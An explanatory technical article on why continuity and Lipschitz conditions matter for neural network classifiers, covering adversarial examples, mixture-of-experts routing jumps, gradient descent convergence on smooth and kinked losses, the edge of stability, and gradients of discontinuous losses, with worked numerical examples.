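# Why continuity of a learned classifier matters for gradient-based training and for robustness arguments

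## What is continuous in a neural network classifier, and what is not?

A neural network classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as an image or an email encoded as a list of numbers, to one of a fixed set of classes. The class it assigns depends on its weights, or parameters, which are numbers that a training procedure sets using examples with known classes. Most classifiers work in two stages. The network first computes a real number, called the score (or one score per class), and a simple rule then converts the score into a class. A function is continuous if small enough changes in what goes into it cause only small changes in what comes out. The first stage is usually continuous, but the second is not.

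Two easily confused arguments about classifiers involve continuity. The first is about training, where the standard method, gradient descent, improves the weights in many small steps and relies on those steps having gradual effects. The second is about robustness, where one might hope that the class stays the same if a small change to the input barely changes the score.

### From an input to a decision

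A network computes its score in layers. Leonardi and Spallanzani (2020), in *Analytical aspects of non-differentiable neural networks*, write each layer as a function of the previous layer's output and the layer's own parameters. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result, and applies a fixed non-linear function, called the activation function, to each number. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

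Take a toy spam filter with two input numbers, x₁ and x₂. Its first layer computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂).

Its second layer computes z = h₁ − 3h₂ − 1.9, and the logistic function 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns z into a score between 0 and 1. For the input (1, 2), h₁ = 2, h₂ = 0 and z = 0.1, so the score is about 0.525.

The filter compares the score with a fixed threshold, here 0.5. Its decision is discrete, either "spam" if the score is at least 0.5 or "not spam" otherwise, so (1, 2) is spam. If we lower x₂ to 1.9, the score is exactly 0.5 and the decision is still "spam". At 1.899, the score is 0.49975 and the decision is "not spam". This last change of 0.001 in the input changed the score by only 0.00025, but it switched the decision from one class to the other because the decision has no intermediate values.

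With more than two classes, the network usually computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. The margin is the distance from the score to the threshold when there are two classes, and the top score minus the runner-up when there are more. The email at (1, 2) has a margin of 0.025, and scores of 4.1, 3.8 and 0.2 give a margin of 0.3.

Suppose the email at (1, 1.9) really is spam, and its sender lowers x₂ to 1.899 to get it past the filter. The altered email is an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make the classifier get it wrong. In an image, the change can be too small to see. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the subject to two groups. Biggio and colleagues used deliberately altered inputs to evade neural networks and support vector machines (an older kind of classifier). Szegedy and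 colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example".

### What the definition of continuity promises

Under the usual definition, a function f is continuous at a point x if, for every output tolerance ε (epsilon) greater than zero, there is an input tolerance δ (delta) greater than zero such that f(x′) is within ε of f(x) whenever x′ is within δ of x. However small the output tolerance, keeping the input close enough to x is sufficient to meet it.

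The definition lets δ be any positive number, however small, and lets it differ from one point to the next. A continuous function can therefore be extremely steep, but it cannot jump. The filter's decision does jump at the input (1, 1.9). If "spam" is coded as 1 and "not spam" as 0, no δ satisfies the definition there when ε is one half.

### Continuity in the input and continuity in the parameters

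The score s(x; θ) depends on the input x and on θ, which stands for all the weights together. It is continuous in the input if it is a continuous function of x when θ is fixed, and continuous in the parameters if it is a continuous function of θ when x is fixed. Robustness arguments use continuity in the input, because the spammer can edit the email but cannot change the weights. The argument about gradient descent uses continuity in the parameters, because training changes the weights while the examples stay the same.

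An ordinary layer only multiplies and adds its inputs and weights, so its output is continuous in both. Other functions can be continuous in one but not the other. Let step(z) be 0 for negative z and 1 otherwise. Then w·step(x) is continuous in the weight w but jumps in the input x, and x·step(w) does the reverse. Leonardi and Spallanzani study quantised networks, which restrict weights and activations to a few values so that they can run on small, cheap chips. Both patterns occur in these networks. If a network rounds its weights before use but has continuous activations, its score is continuous in the input but jumps in the unrounded weights. If it has step activations and an ordinary last layer, its score is continuous in that layer's weights but can jump in the input.

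A network's output can also change more steeply with its weights than with its input. The two-layer product w₂·w₁·x has slope w₂w₁ in x, which is constant once training has ended. With x fixed at 1, the slope in the weights grows without limit as the weights grow.

### Stronger conditions

Continuity alone guarantees little, so most theorems about networks assume a stronger condition. For each common condition, the table gives a function that satisfies it and a stronger property that the function lacks.

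| Condition | What it requires | Example | What the example lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | For each point and each ε, some δ | 1/x for x > 0 | One δ for all points: it must shrink as x nears 0 |
| Uniformly continuous | For each ε, one δ that works at every point | √x for x ≥ 0 | A bound on its slope near 0 |
| Locally Lipschitz | Around each point, a bound on steepness | exp(x) | One bound for the whole line |
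| Lipschitz | One number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input | ReLU, with L = 1 | A derivative at 0, where it has a kink |
| Differentiable | A derivative at every point | x³ | A limit on how fast the derivative changes |
| L-smooth | A derivative that changes by at most L times the distance moved | x², with L = 2 | A bound on the slope itself |

The smallest L that works in the fourth row is the function's Lipschitz constant. For a differentiable function on a convex set (one that contains the line segment between any two of its points, such as an interval), this constant is the least upper bound on the size of the gradient.

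The rows do not form a single chain of implications. A Lipschitz function is both uniformly continuous and locally Lipschitz, and a function with either of those properties is continuous. Neither of the two implies the other, since √x is uniformly continuous but infinitely steep at 0, and exp(x) is locally Lipschitz but not uniformly continuous. Every differentiable function is continuous, but it need not be locally Lipschitz. The counterexamples are unusual, such as x^(3/2)·sin(1/x) with the value 0 at 0, which has a derivative everywhere on the interval from 0 to 1 but has unbounded slope near 0. An L-smooth function is always locally Lipschitz because its derivative is continuous, but it need not be Lipschitz, as x² shows.

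These distinctions matter less in practice. A locally Lipschitz function has a derivative at almost every point (the exceptions have total volume zero), so kinks like ReLU's are rare. On a closed and bounded set of inputs, such as images with pixel values between 0 and 1, every continuous function is uniformly continuous and every locally Lipschitz function is Lipschitz. Continuity alone does not make a function Lipschitz on such a set, since √x is continuous on [0, 1] but not Lipschitz.

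Convergence proofs for gradient descent usually assume L-smoothness, and robustness arguments use the Lipschitz constant and the margin to guarantee that sufficiently small input changes won't alter the decision.

### Which parts of a network are continuous

If every layer is continuous, so is the whole network. The proof works backwards from the output. For any tolerance ε on the score, continuity of the last layer gives a tolerance on that layer's input, continuity of the layer before gives a tolerance on its own input, and so on back to a tolerance δ on the original input. If the layers are also Lipschitz, the network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of theirs. Ten layers with constant 2 each give a bound of 1,024, though the network's true constant may be far lower.

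Most standard parts of a neural network are Lipschitz continuous. Matrix multiplication is Lipschitz in its input, and its constant is the matrix's largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives constants of 1 for ReLU and tanh, about 1.13 for GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU), 1/4 for the logistic function, and 1/2 for softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1. Earlier papers gave 1 for both the logistic function and softmax, which is a valid bound but not the smallest. A skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, raises the layer's constant by at most 1. However, Brau and colleagues note that layer normalisation, which rescales a vector by its own spread, amplifies changes without limit as the spread goes to zero.

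Attention, the central component of the transformers behind today's language models, is continuous but has no global Lipschitz constant. An attention layer takes a sequence of vectors, one per token (a word or piece of a word), and replaces each with a weighted average of all of them. The weights come from a softmax over dot products between the vectors. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that the slope of this map has no upper bound. They set one token to zero, which makes all its dot products zero and its output the plain average of the sequence. If that token moves slightly away from zero, the softmax gives more weight to some of the other tokens, and the further apart those tokens lie, the faster the average changes. For example, with one-dimensional tokens 0, 10 and −10 and all learned weights equal to 1, the first output changes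 67 times as fast as the first token. With tokens 0, 100 and −100, it changes 6,667 times as fast.

Attention fails to be Lipschitz only because its inputs can be unbounded. Kim and colleagues point out that it is Lipschitz on a bounded set of token vectors, and *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) finds the same for sequences of fixed length. The Lipschitz constant then depends on how large the inputs may be, and the local bounds that Luo and colleagues collect also grow with sequence length.

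The parts that break continuity all contain a comparison with an abrupt consequence.

- A step activation outputs 0 below some value and 1 from that value on.
- Rounding is a staircase of such steps, flat between jumps.
- Choosing the largest score breaks continuity at ties. The largest value is a continuous function of the scores, and only its index jumps. Brau and colleagues draw the consequence that no classifier is Lipschitz, unless it gives every input the same class; people who speak of a "Lipschitz classifier" mean that its score is Lipschitz.
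- Top-k routing selects which parts of the network to run at all.

Top-k routing deserves the most attention because it occurs inside the network, before any threshold, and many large language and vision models use it. A sparse mixture-of-experts layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a gate that scores each expert for each input. The layer runs only the k experts with the highest gate scores and combines their outputs. For example, suppose k is 1 and there are two experts, one that always outputs +1 and one that always outputs −1. If their gate scores are 0.501 and 0.499, the layer outputs +1. Swapping the scores changes each by only 0.002, but the output becomes −1. A model with such a layer can therefore have a discontinuous score, regardless of the decision rule applied to it.

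*Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a sparse mixture-of-experts layer is smooth within each region where the same k experts are active, and that it jumps where an active and an inactive expert tie. These ties have zero volume, but a set with zero volume can still come arbitrarily close to every input, just as the rational numbers have zero total length yet come arbitrarily close to every real number. The paper therefore bounds the volume near the ties. Within a large ball of radius R, the share of inputs within ε of a tie among n + 1 experts shrinks at least as fast as (ε/R)ⁿ, so nearly all the volume near a jump is near a two-way tie. The paper also proves that an input drifting at random will almost surely hit a tie eventually, and that the first tie it hits involves just two experts. The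 analysis covers a single layer with gate scores linear in that layer's input, so it does not directly measure how close real images or sentences come to a jump in a deep network.

The jump occurs because top-k sets an expert's weight to zero when that weight was not close to zero. *ReMoE* (2024) removes the jump by replacing top-k with a ReLU, which switches an expert off only once its weight has reached zero.

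Top-k routing makes the layer's output discontinuous in the parameters as well as the input, since a small change to the gate's weights or to the input can swap experts. *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples* (2026) gives an extreme case in which the gate's output is Lipschitz in its parameter θ, with slope at most 3/4, but the layer's top-1 output is the sign of sin(x/θ), which flips faster and faster as θ approaches zero.

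### A running example

The logistic function with an adjustable steepness makes a classifier small enough to work out by hand:

s(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−kx)), with k > 0 and threshold 1/2.

The decision is "yes" exactly when x ≥ 0, whatever the value of k. The slope of the score at x is k·s(x)·(1 − s(x)), which reaches its maximum of k/4 at x = 0, where s(x) = 1/2. The score's Lipschitz constant in the input is therefore k/4, so for any output tolerance ε, any two inputs within δ = 4ε/k of each other have scores within ε. The score is also L-smooth, with L about 0.096k².

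With k = 4, the steepest slope is 1, and the score rises from 0.01 to 0.99 over an x-interval of about 2.3. With k = 1,000, the steepest slope is 250, and the same rise takes an interval of about 0.009. Plotted from −1 to 1, the second curve looks like a step, but it still satisfies every condition in the table.

Here k acts as a weight, so the score also has a slope with respect to a parameter. For a fixed x, the score changes by at most |x|/4 per unit of k. At x = 0.005 that limit is 0.00125, however large k becomes. But at k = 1,000, moving the input from −0.005 to 0.005 raises the score from 0.007 to 0.993.

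## Why does gradient descent need a continuous loss, and is continuity enough?

Gradient descent improves a classifier by repeating one small calculation. It starts from the loss, a single number that measures how badly the classifier does on the training examples, and computes how steeply the loss rises or falls with each weight. It then moves every weight a little way downhill. If f(θ) is the loss at weights θ, one step is

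θ′ = θ − η∇f(θ).

Here ∇f(θ) is the gradient, which lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and η (eta) is the step size, or learning rate.

Gradient descent uses the slope at the current weights to predict how the loss will change over a short step. If the loss jumps, the slope on one side of the jump gives no information about the value on the other side, so this prediction only makes sense for a loss that is continuous in the parameters. Continuity isn't enough, though. The slope must also be nonzero and change slowly enough to stay accurate over the length of the step.

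### A classifier with one weight

A training set has four points on a line, with −2 and −1 labeled negative and 1 and 2 labeled positive. The classifier has a single weight b. It gives each point x the score x − b and predicts positive when the score is above 0. If b starts at 1.5, the classifier gets only the point 1 wrong, so its error rate is 1/4.

Any b between −1 and 1 would classify all four points correctly, but gradient descent on the error rate can't get there from b = 1.5. The error rate changes only when b passes a training point. It is 1/4 for every b from 1 up to 2, so its slope at 1.5 is 0 and a gradient step leaves b unchanged.

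The usual remedy is to minimise a different loss, such as the logistic loss. Let m be the score for a positive point and minus the score for a negative one, so that m is positive when the decision is right and grows with the margin. The logistic loss of a point is log(1 + exp(−m)), which is the two-class form of cross-entropy. At b = 1.5, the slopes of this loss with respect to b are −0.03, −0.08, 0.62 and 0.38 for the four points from left to right. Their mean is about 0.22, so decreasing b from 1.5 lowers the mean loss. With a step size of 1, gradient descent produces the following values.

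| Step | b | Error rate | Slope of error rate | Mean logistic loss | Slope of logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.500 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.389 | 0.224 |
| 1 | 1.276 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.343 | 0.191 |
| 2 | 1.085 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.309 | 0.163 |
| 3 | 0.922 | 0 | 0 | 0.284 | 0.139 |

If the slope at b = 1.5 held over the whole first step, the loss would fall by 0.224 × 0.224, or about 0.050. It actually falls by 0.046, which is close but slightly less. The error rate stays at 1/4 until b passes 1, then drops abruptly to 0.

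### When does a surrogate loss also lower the error rate?

A surrogate loss is a continuous loss that is minimized in place of the error rate. This substitution needs some justification, and for the logistic loss, part of it is an upper bound on the error rate. A misclassified point has m ≤ 0, so its logistic loss is at least log 2, or about 0.693. The error rate is therefore at most the mean logistic loss divided by 0.693, and n points with a mean loss below 0.693/n contain no errors. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. For four points the limit is 0.173, and the four-point rule makes no errors at b = 0 even though its mean loss there is 0.220, the lowest it reaches.

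A stronger argument concerns the whole population of inputs instead of a training set. Suppose that a certain input is positive with probability p. Its expected logistic loss at score s is

p·log(1 + exp(−s)) + (1 − p)·log(1 + exp(s)),

and this is smallest at s = log(p/(1 − p)). That score is positive exactly when p is above 1/2. Comparing it with 0 therefore picks the likelier class, and no rule can make fewer errors than that.

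*Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) shows that minimising the expected value of a convex surrogate loss is guaranteed to minimise the error rate if and only if the loss has a negative derivative at m = 0, where m is the true label (±1) times the classifier's score. (A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never lies below the graph.) The logistic loss and the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), both meet this condition. The loss max(0, −m) does not, because it has a kink at 0, and a classifier can minimise it by giving every input a score of 0. The theory also covers classifiers that only come close to the minimum. If the expected logistic loss is within 0.005 of its lowest possible value, the error rate is within 0.1 of its lowest.

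These results assume that the score can be any function of the input. A restricted classifier can minimise the surrogate and still make avoidable errors. For example, with one negative point at 0, ten positive points at 1 and again the score x − b, setting b = 0.5 classifies all eleven correctly. But the logistic loss is smallest at b ≈ −1.43, which misclassifies the negative point, because slightly larger margins on ten points reduce the total loss by more than the one error adds. If training can also adjust a steepness k in the score k(x − b), the problem disappears, because with b = 0.5 the loss tends to zero as k grows. Large networks have far more freedom than this, so the population result is more relevant to them, but it does not imply that gradient descent will find the minimum or that a finite training set represents the population.

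### Continuous losses with no useful slope

The error rate has jumps and is flat between them. In the four-point example, the flatness, not the jumps, stopped gradient descent, and a continuous function can also have flat regions.

The Cantor function rises continuously from 0 to 1 as θ goes from 0 to 1, but its slope is 0 almost everywhere. It equals 1/2 on the middle third of the interval, 1/4 and 3/4 on the middle thirds of the two remaining pieces, and so on. These flat parts have a total length of 1/3 + 2/9 + 4/27 + … = 1. After n rounds, the function rises by 1/2ⁿ across each remaining piece, and because this amount shrinks to zero, the function has no jumps. If a loss had this shape, a weight initialized at random would lie on a flat part with probability 1, and gradient descent would never move it.

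Lipschitz continuity excludes functions like the Cantor function, which is not constant even though its slope is 0 almost everywhere. After n steps of constructing the Cantor set, each remaining interval is 1/3ⁿ wide, and the function rises by 1/2ⁿ across it. Its average slope there is (3/2)ⁿ, which grows without limit as n increases, so the function is not Lipschitz. A Lipschitz function equals its starting value plus the integral of its slope, so if its slope is 0 almost everywhere, it is constant.

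Even a Lipschitz loss can be nearly flat. In the four-point example, if we replace each point's error (0 or 1) with 1/(1 + exp(km)), the steep logistic curve of the running example, and set k = 1,000, the resulting loss very closely approximates the error rate. But at b = 1.5, where the nearest training points are 0.5 away, the slope is about 4 × 10⁻²¹⁵, so gradient descent would not move b noticeably in any feasible number of steps.

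Taking a logarithm restores the slope. The logistic loss of the same steep score, log(1 + exp(−km)), has a slope close to k at every clearly misclassified point, however far it is from the threshold. At b = 1.5 the mean slope is now 250. This is one advantage of training on cross-entropy instead of the predicted probability of an error.

The early history of neural networks turned on the same obstacle. Leonardi and Spallanzani recall that the artificial neurons of McCulloch and Pitts, Rosenblatt's perceptron and Widrow and Hoff's ADALINE all had binary outputs. Researchers struggled to derive an error signal for networks with several layers of such units, and progress resumed when they adopted differentiable activation functions. (Networks that keep their jumps need special training methods, which the next section covers.)

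### How long can a step be?

When the loss has a gradient, L-smoothness gives a precise bound on how far a step can rely on it. This result is known as the descent lemma. *The Road Taken* (2026) cites a 1970 textbook for it, so it is much older than deep learning.

Write g for the gradient at the current weights, ∇f(θ), and |g| for its length. The change in the loss over a step is the total of the slopes met along the way:

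f(θ′) − f(θ) = −η∫₀¹ ∇f(θ − tηg)·g dt.

If the gradient stayed equal to g throughout, the right-hand side would be −η|g|², which is the change that the bet counts on. The gradient does change, but L-smoothness limits by how much. A fraction t of the way along, the weights have moved a distance tη|g|, so the gradient differs from g by at most L·tη|g|. Adding up that worst case from t = 0 to t = 1 costs at most Lη²|g|²/2. Therefore

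f(θ′) ≤ f(θ) − η(1 − Lη/2)|g|².

The bracket is positive whenever η is below 2/L, so any such step lowers the loss unless the gradient is zero. The guaranteed decrease is largest at η = 1/L, where it equals |g|²/(2L).

In the four-point example, the slope of each point's loss is a logistic function of b, apart from its sign. Logistic functions have Lipschitz constant 1/4, so L is at most 1/4 and no step size below 8 can increase the loss. For the first step in the table, with η = 1, the lemma guarantees that the loss falls by at least 0.044, and it fell by 0.046.

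The step-size limit 2/L cannot be raised in general. On f(θ) = Lθ²/2, a gradient step multiplies θ by 1 − ηL. At η = 2/L that factor is −1, so θ switches sign at every step and never gets closer to the minimum. When η is above 2/L, the magnitude of θ grows without bound.

Applying the lemma repeatedly gives a convergence guarantee. The loss can't fall below its minimum, so the guaranteed decreases can't add up to more than the initial gap between the loss and that minimum. With η = 1/L, at least one of the first K steps must start from a point where |g|² is at most 2L/K times that gap. For large K, the gradient at that point is close to zero, but the point may be on a plateau or near a saddle point (a minimum in some directions and a maximum in others) rather than near a minimum.

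### Networks with kinks

ReLU networks do not satisfy the lemma's assumption. The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so it changes by 1 over an arbitrarily small distance, and no L is large enough. Smooth activation functions don't fully solve the problem. The loss (w₂w₁ − 1)²/2 of a two-layer linear network has curvature w₂² in the direction of w₁, which has no upper limit unless the weights are bounded.

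Kinks in the loss, where the gradient does not exist, matter for gradient descent even though a random point almost never lies on one. Descent heads towards local minima, and Kumar (2024), in *GD doesn't make the cut*, cites a result of Laurent and von Brecht that the local minima of ReLU networks typically lie at kinks.

A simple example of a continuous function on which gradient descent with a fixed step size can fail to converge is f(θ) = λ|θ|. Near the minimum of a smooth function, the slope shrinks and so do the steps, but here the slope is λ or −λ everywhere except at zero, so the steps stay the same size. Kumar starts a weight at 0.5053 with step size 0.01. For λ = 1 it ends up alternating between 0.0053 and −0.0047, and for λ = 100 it alternates between 0.5053 and −0.4947. Engineers add such a term to the loss to push weights towards zero so that they can delete the small ones, but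 here the heavier penalty leaves the weight larger. Kumar found the same reversal when fine-tuning VGG16, an image network. With plain gradient descent and a heavy penalty, fewer than 0.2% of the weights finished below 10⁻⁵ in size, compared with more than 90% under a much lighter penalty.

A theory for such losses needs a replacement for the gradient that exists at kinks. A locally Lipschitz loss has a gradient at almost every point. Its Clarke subdifferential at a given point is the set of limits of gradients at points approaching it, together with the weighted averages of those limits. Each member of the set is called a subgradient. For |θ| at 0, the subdifferential is the interval from −1 to 1. A point is critical if its subdifferential contains 0, which generalises the condition that the gradient is zero.

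Even local Lipschitz continuity is not enough by itself to make a convergence guarantee useful. Davis, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic subgradient method converges on tame functions*, point to a function of one variable with Lipschitz constant 1 whose Clarke subdifferential is the interval from 0 to 1 at every point. Because that interval contains 0, every point is critical, so a proof that an algorithm reaches a critical point would be useless for this function.

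Their theorem excludes such functions by requiring that the graph of the loss split into finitely many smooth pieces that fit together in a regular way. This holds for "tame" functions, a class that includes anything built from polynomials, exponentials, logarithms and maxima by ordinary composition. Losses of ReLU networks belong to it. The theorem has three further assumptions:

- The step sizes shrink, but slowly. Their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.
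- The weights stay within some bounded region.
- The random error in each gradient averages to zero and has limited variance. (Training usually estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, a method known as stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.)

Under these conditions, with probability 1, the loss converges to some value and every limit point of the weights is critical.

The proof compares the sequence of weights with a continuous curve that always moves along a negative subgradient. The weights follow such a curve more closely as the step sizes shrink. For tame functions, the ordinary chain rule holds along almost all of the curve, so the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the shortest subgradient. This rate is positive except at critical points, so the weights cannot keep returning to a non-critical point.

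The theorem gives no rate of convergence and does not guarantee a good critical point. Davis and colleagues give (1 − max(0, w))² as a simple function that earlier theorems did not cover. It is the loss of a single ReLU with input 1 and target 1. The minimum is at w = 1, but every negative w is also critical because the function equals 1 everywhere there. A weight that starts at −0.5 therefore satisfies the theorem's conclusion immediately, but training never changes it.

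Training software applies the chain rule one operation at a time and uses a fixed value for the derivative at a kink, usually 0 for ReLU. The result need not be a subgradient. For example, the function max(0, x) − max(0, −x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. At x = 0, however, the software returns 0 − 0 = 0, which wrongly suggests that x = 0 is a critical point.

Bolte and Pauwels (2020), in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning*, defined conservative fields to describe what the software computes. A conservative field assigns a set of vectors to each point so that adding up any choice of these vectors along a path gives the change in the function between its ends, which means the total around a closed loop is zero. In the example, the field contains only 1 away from the origin and both 0 and 1 at the origin. The extra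 0 doesn't change the total, because a moving path spends no time at a single point. They proved that every conservative field equals the ordinary gradient almost everywhere, and that the Clarke subdifferential is the smallest one whose sets are convex. They also showed that automatic differentiation always produces a vector from such a field, and used this to prove that the loss converges under SGD as programmers implement it.

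Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. Xiao, Hu and Toh (2023) write in *Stochastic Subgradient Methods with Guaranteed Global Stability in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* that many earlier theorems assumed that the weights stay bounded. They proved it for losses that grow without limit as the weights do. Cross-entropy does not always grow this way, but adding a penalty on the size of the weights ensures that it does. Their results cover Adam, a widely used variant of SGD that scales each weight's step separately. The results also allow step sizes that are small but never shrink to zero, if training passes through the examples in a reshuffled order each time. In that case the weights settle near the critical points instead of converging to them. Mechanical differentiation can create infinitely many false critical points, but they showed that training avoids these with probability 1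 if the initial weights are random.

In *Decentralized Stochastic Subgradient-type Methods with Communication Compression for Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization*, Zhang, Xiao and Liu (2026) study training spread over many machines that exchange compressed messages. They report that most convergence proofs for such training still assume a convex or smooth loss, and they extend the conservative-field approach to this setting.

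### Do kinks slow training down?

Kumar argues that the gap between the two theories matters in practice, partly because of step sizes. Training scripts commonly multiply the learning rate by a constant factor, such as 1/10, at regular intervals. The step sizes then have a finite sum, which violates the first assumption of Davis and colleagues, so their theorem does not apply to those runs.

Kumar's main argument is that convergence rates derived under L-smoothness overstate how fast ReLU networks train. Gradient descent needs on the order of 1/e steps to bring a convex L-smooth loss within e of its minimum, but on the order of 1/e² steps if the loss is convex and Lipschitz but has kinks. For e = 0.001, ignoring constants, that is a thousand steps against a million. But both figures are worst-case bounds for convex problems, and the loss of a deep network is not convex, so we can't tell from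 them how large the difference is in a real training run.

Kumar's experiments address this more directly. He trained two image networks, VGG11 and the deeper VGG19, with four activation functions: ReLU, GELU, and Softplus with β = 100 and β = 1,000. Softplus, log(1 + exp(βx))/β, is a smoothed ReLU whose bend becomes sharper as β increases. Without batch normalisation (a layer that rescales activations using the statistics of each batch), the smoother activations generally converged faster, especially in the deeper network. With batch normalisation, the differences disappeared.

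The Softplus results make it hard to attribute the difference to kinks themselves. Softplus with β = 1,000 was slower than with β = 100, as one would expect if sharp bends slow training. But it was also slower than ReLU, which has an actual kink, even though the two functions' outputs never differ by more than 0.0007. Kumar has no principled explanation for this and calls these results exploratory. Unlike ReLU, GELU also has a non-zero slope for most negative inputs, and that alone could help.

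He also notes that his analysis covers only a convex special case, a single-layer ReLU network whose targets are never positive, and that he knows of no rigorous way to analyse general networks with kinks. He leaves out dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training, because it makes the loss discontinuous.

### Training with steps that are too long

For smooth networks, the descent lemma suggests keeping the step size below 2/L, but practical training does not follow this rule. The sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives (its Hessian), measures the curvature in the most curved direction and acts as a local version of L. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues trained networks with a fixed step size η, using all the examples in every step. The sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed close to it. The loss then went up and down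 from step to step but continued to fall over longer periods. They named this regime the edge of stability.

Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, gives the example of a three-layer GELU network trained on CIFAR-10 with step size η = 0.5. Its sharpness levels off near the predicted value of 2/η = 4. *The Road Taken* reports similar behaviour for Adam and several other optimisers, although the sharpness settles at a somewhat different level from the one standard theory predicts for each optimiser.

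On a quadratic loss, training at or beyond this threshold would never converge. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) describes Damian and colleagues' explanation of why networks don't diverge, which they call self-stabilisation. Once the sharpness exceeds 2/η, the weights start to oscillate along the most curved direction. Averaged over an oscillation, the gradient gains an extra component that pushes the weights towards lower sharpness until they are stable again.

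The two-weight loss f(x, y) = yx²/2, where y is the curvature in the x direction, shows the mechanism. With η = 0.5, the threshold is 4. Suppose training starts at x = 0.1 and y = 4.2, just above the threshold. Each step multiplies x by 1 − y/2, which is −1.1 at first, so x changes sign and grows. Each step also lowers y by x²/4, so y falls faster as the swings grow. After 17 steps, y drops below 4, with x swinging by about 0.32 to either side. The swings then shrink, and y settles near 3.8. On a quadratic loss, the curvature is fixed, so if it started above the threshold, the swings would keep growing.

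This accounts for stability at the edge, but not for why training arrives there. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) observes that earlier explanations took the initial rise in sharpness for granted without identifying its mechanism. Litman's answer begins with an exact version of the descent lemma. If d is the step just taken, the change in the loss is

−(|d|²/2η)(2 − ηr),

where r is a weighted average of the curvature along that step. The lemma replaces r by its upper bound L; without that replacement, the formula shows that the loss falls exactly when r is below 2/η. Adding the formula up over a whole run makes the left-hand side equal to the total fall in the loss, which is finite. If the squared step lengths add up to an ever larger total, the average of r, weighted by those squared lengths, must therefore approach 2/η. Curvature can't stay far above 2/η either, because the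 steps would then grow exponentially.

Litman's theorem depends heavily on its condition about step lengths. In the four-point example with η = 1, the curvature never exceeds about 0.15, well below the threshold of 2, and nothing forces it upwards, because b converges and the squared step lengths have a small finite sum. The theorem shows that a run which keeps moving must reach the edge, but it doesn't explain why networks keep moving. Litman notes that it also doesn't predict how long training stays at the edge or how the loss falls in the meantime, and that it requires continuous second derivatives, which excludes ReLU networks unless they are smoothed first. *Edge Flow* (2026) models what happens at the edge in continuous time, and its model reproduces both the spikes in the loss and the oscillation of the sharpness.

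Kumar doubts that the phenomenon tells us much about neural networks. He proves that gradient descent never diverges on a convex loss with bounded slopes, whatever the step size, and demonstrates this with the Huber loss, which is quadratic near zero and linear further out. The four-point loss behaves the same way. With η = 40, five times the limit of 8 derived above, b goes from 1.5 to −7.4, then to 12.5, then to −7.5, and keeps swinging. It cannot diverge, because the slope is never more than 1/2 in size and every step moves b back towards the middle. But the loss rises from 0.39 at the start to 2.98 at b = −7.4, and it never falls below 0.39. Kumar counts any run that avoids divergence as unstable convergence, which is a much weaker property than the one Cohen and colleagues observed, where the loss kept falling while the sharpness stayed near 2/η.

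## What happens to training when the network or the loss jumps?

Sornwanee (2026), in *Differentiable Integer Programming is not Differentiable*, uses a random program to show how a jump can make a computed gradient wrong. The program takes a number x between 0 and 1, draws ε uniformly from the same range, and returns x if ε is below x and 0 otherwise. It returns x with probability x, so its average output is x², which has slope 2x. Training software usually computes a slope for each draw and then averages the slopes. The slope is 1 for draws below x and 0 for draws above x, so the averaged slope is x, half the correct value.

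The missing half comes from the draws that x overtakes. Let x rise from 0.5 to 0.51. Half of all draws were already below x, and their output rises by 0.01, which adds 0.005 to the average. Another 1% of draws lie between 0.5 and 0.51. Their output jumps from 0 to 0.51, which adds 0.0051. The two contributions make up the whole rise from 0.25 to 0.2601, but the computed slopes include only the 0.005. In this example,

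slope of the average = average of the slopes + (height of the jump) × (density of draws at the jump).

The boundary term is the height of the jump, x, times the density of the draws, 1, so it equals x.

Taking more samples doesn't recover the jump's contribution to the gradient, because a sample lands exactly on the boundary with probability 0. At x = 0.5, the correct slope is 1, but the average of 10,000 computed slopes will usually be within 0.01 of 0.5, and a million samples will bring it even closer to 0.5.

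The gradient of a classifier's error rate comes entirely from the boundary term. Over a large population of inputs, the error rate can change smoothly with the weights, but each example contributes a slope of 0, so averaging the slopes misses that change. Continuity removes this problem. In *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, a study of simulators for robot control, Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) prove that averaging the slopes gives the right answer if the simulated motion is locally Lipschitz and the cost has a continuous derivative.

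Sornwanee criticises a method that Geng and colleagues published in 2025 for training a network to solve integer programs. These are optimisation problems whose unknowns must be whole numbers (here 0 or 1). Their loss smooths one step function but keeps another, which switches on a penalty when a solution breaks a constraint. They argued that training only needs the loss to have a slope at almost every point.

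In one dimension, the mistake of leaving out the boundary term helps. For example, if a single unknown is either 0 or 1 and must not exceed 0.95, only 0 is valid. The network outputs the probability of choosing 1. The loss that Geng and colleagues meant to minimise is lowest when this probability is about 0.67, which gives an invalid answer about two times out of three. Without the boundary term, the averaged slopes are positive everywhere, so training lowers the probability to 0. Sornwanee suggests that this may explain the method's good results. But with more unknowns, the averaged slopes need not be the gradient of any function, and there is no simple correction without detailed knowledge of the constraints.

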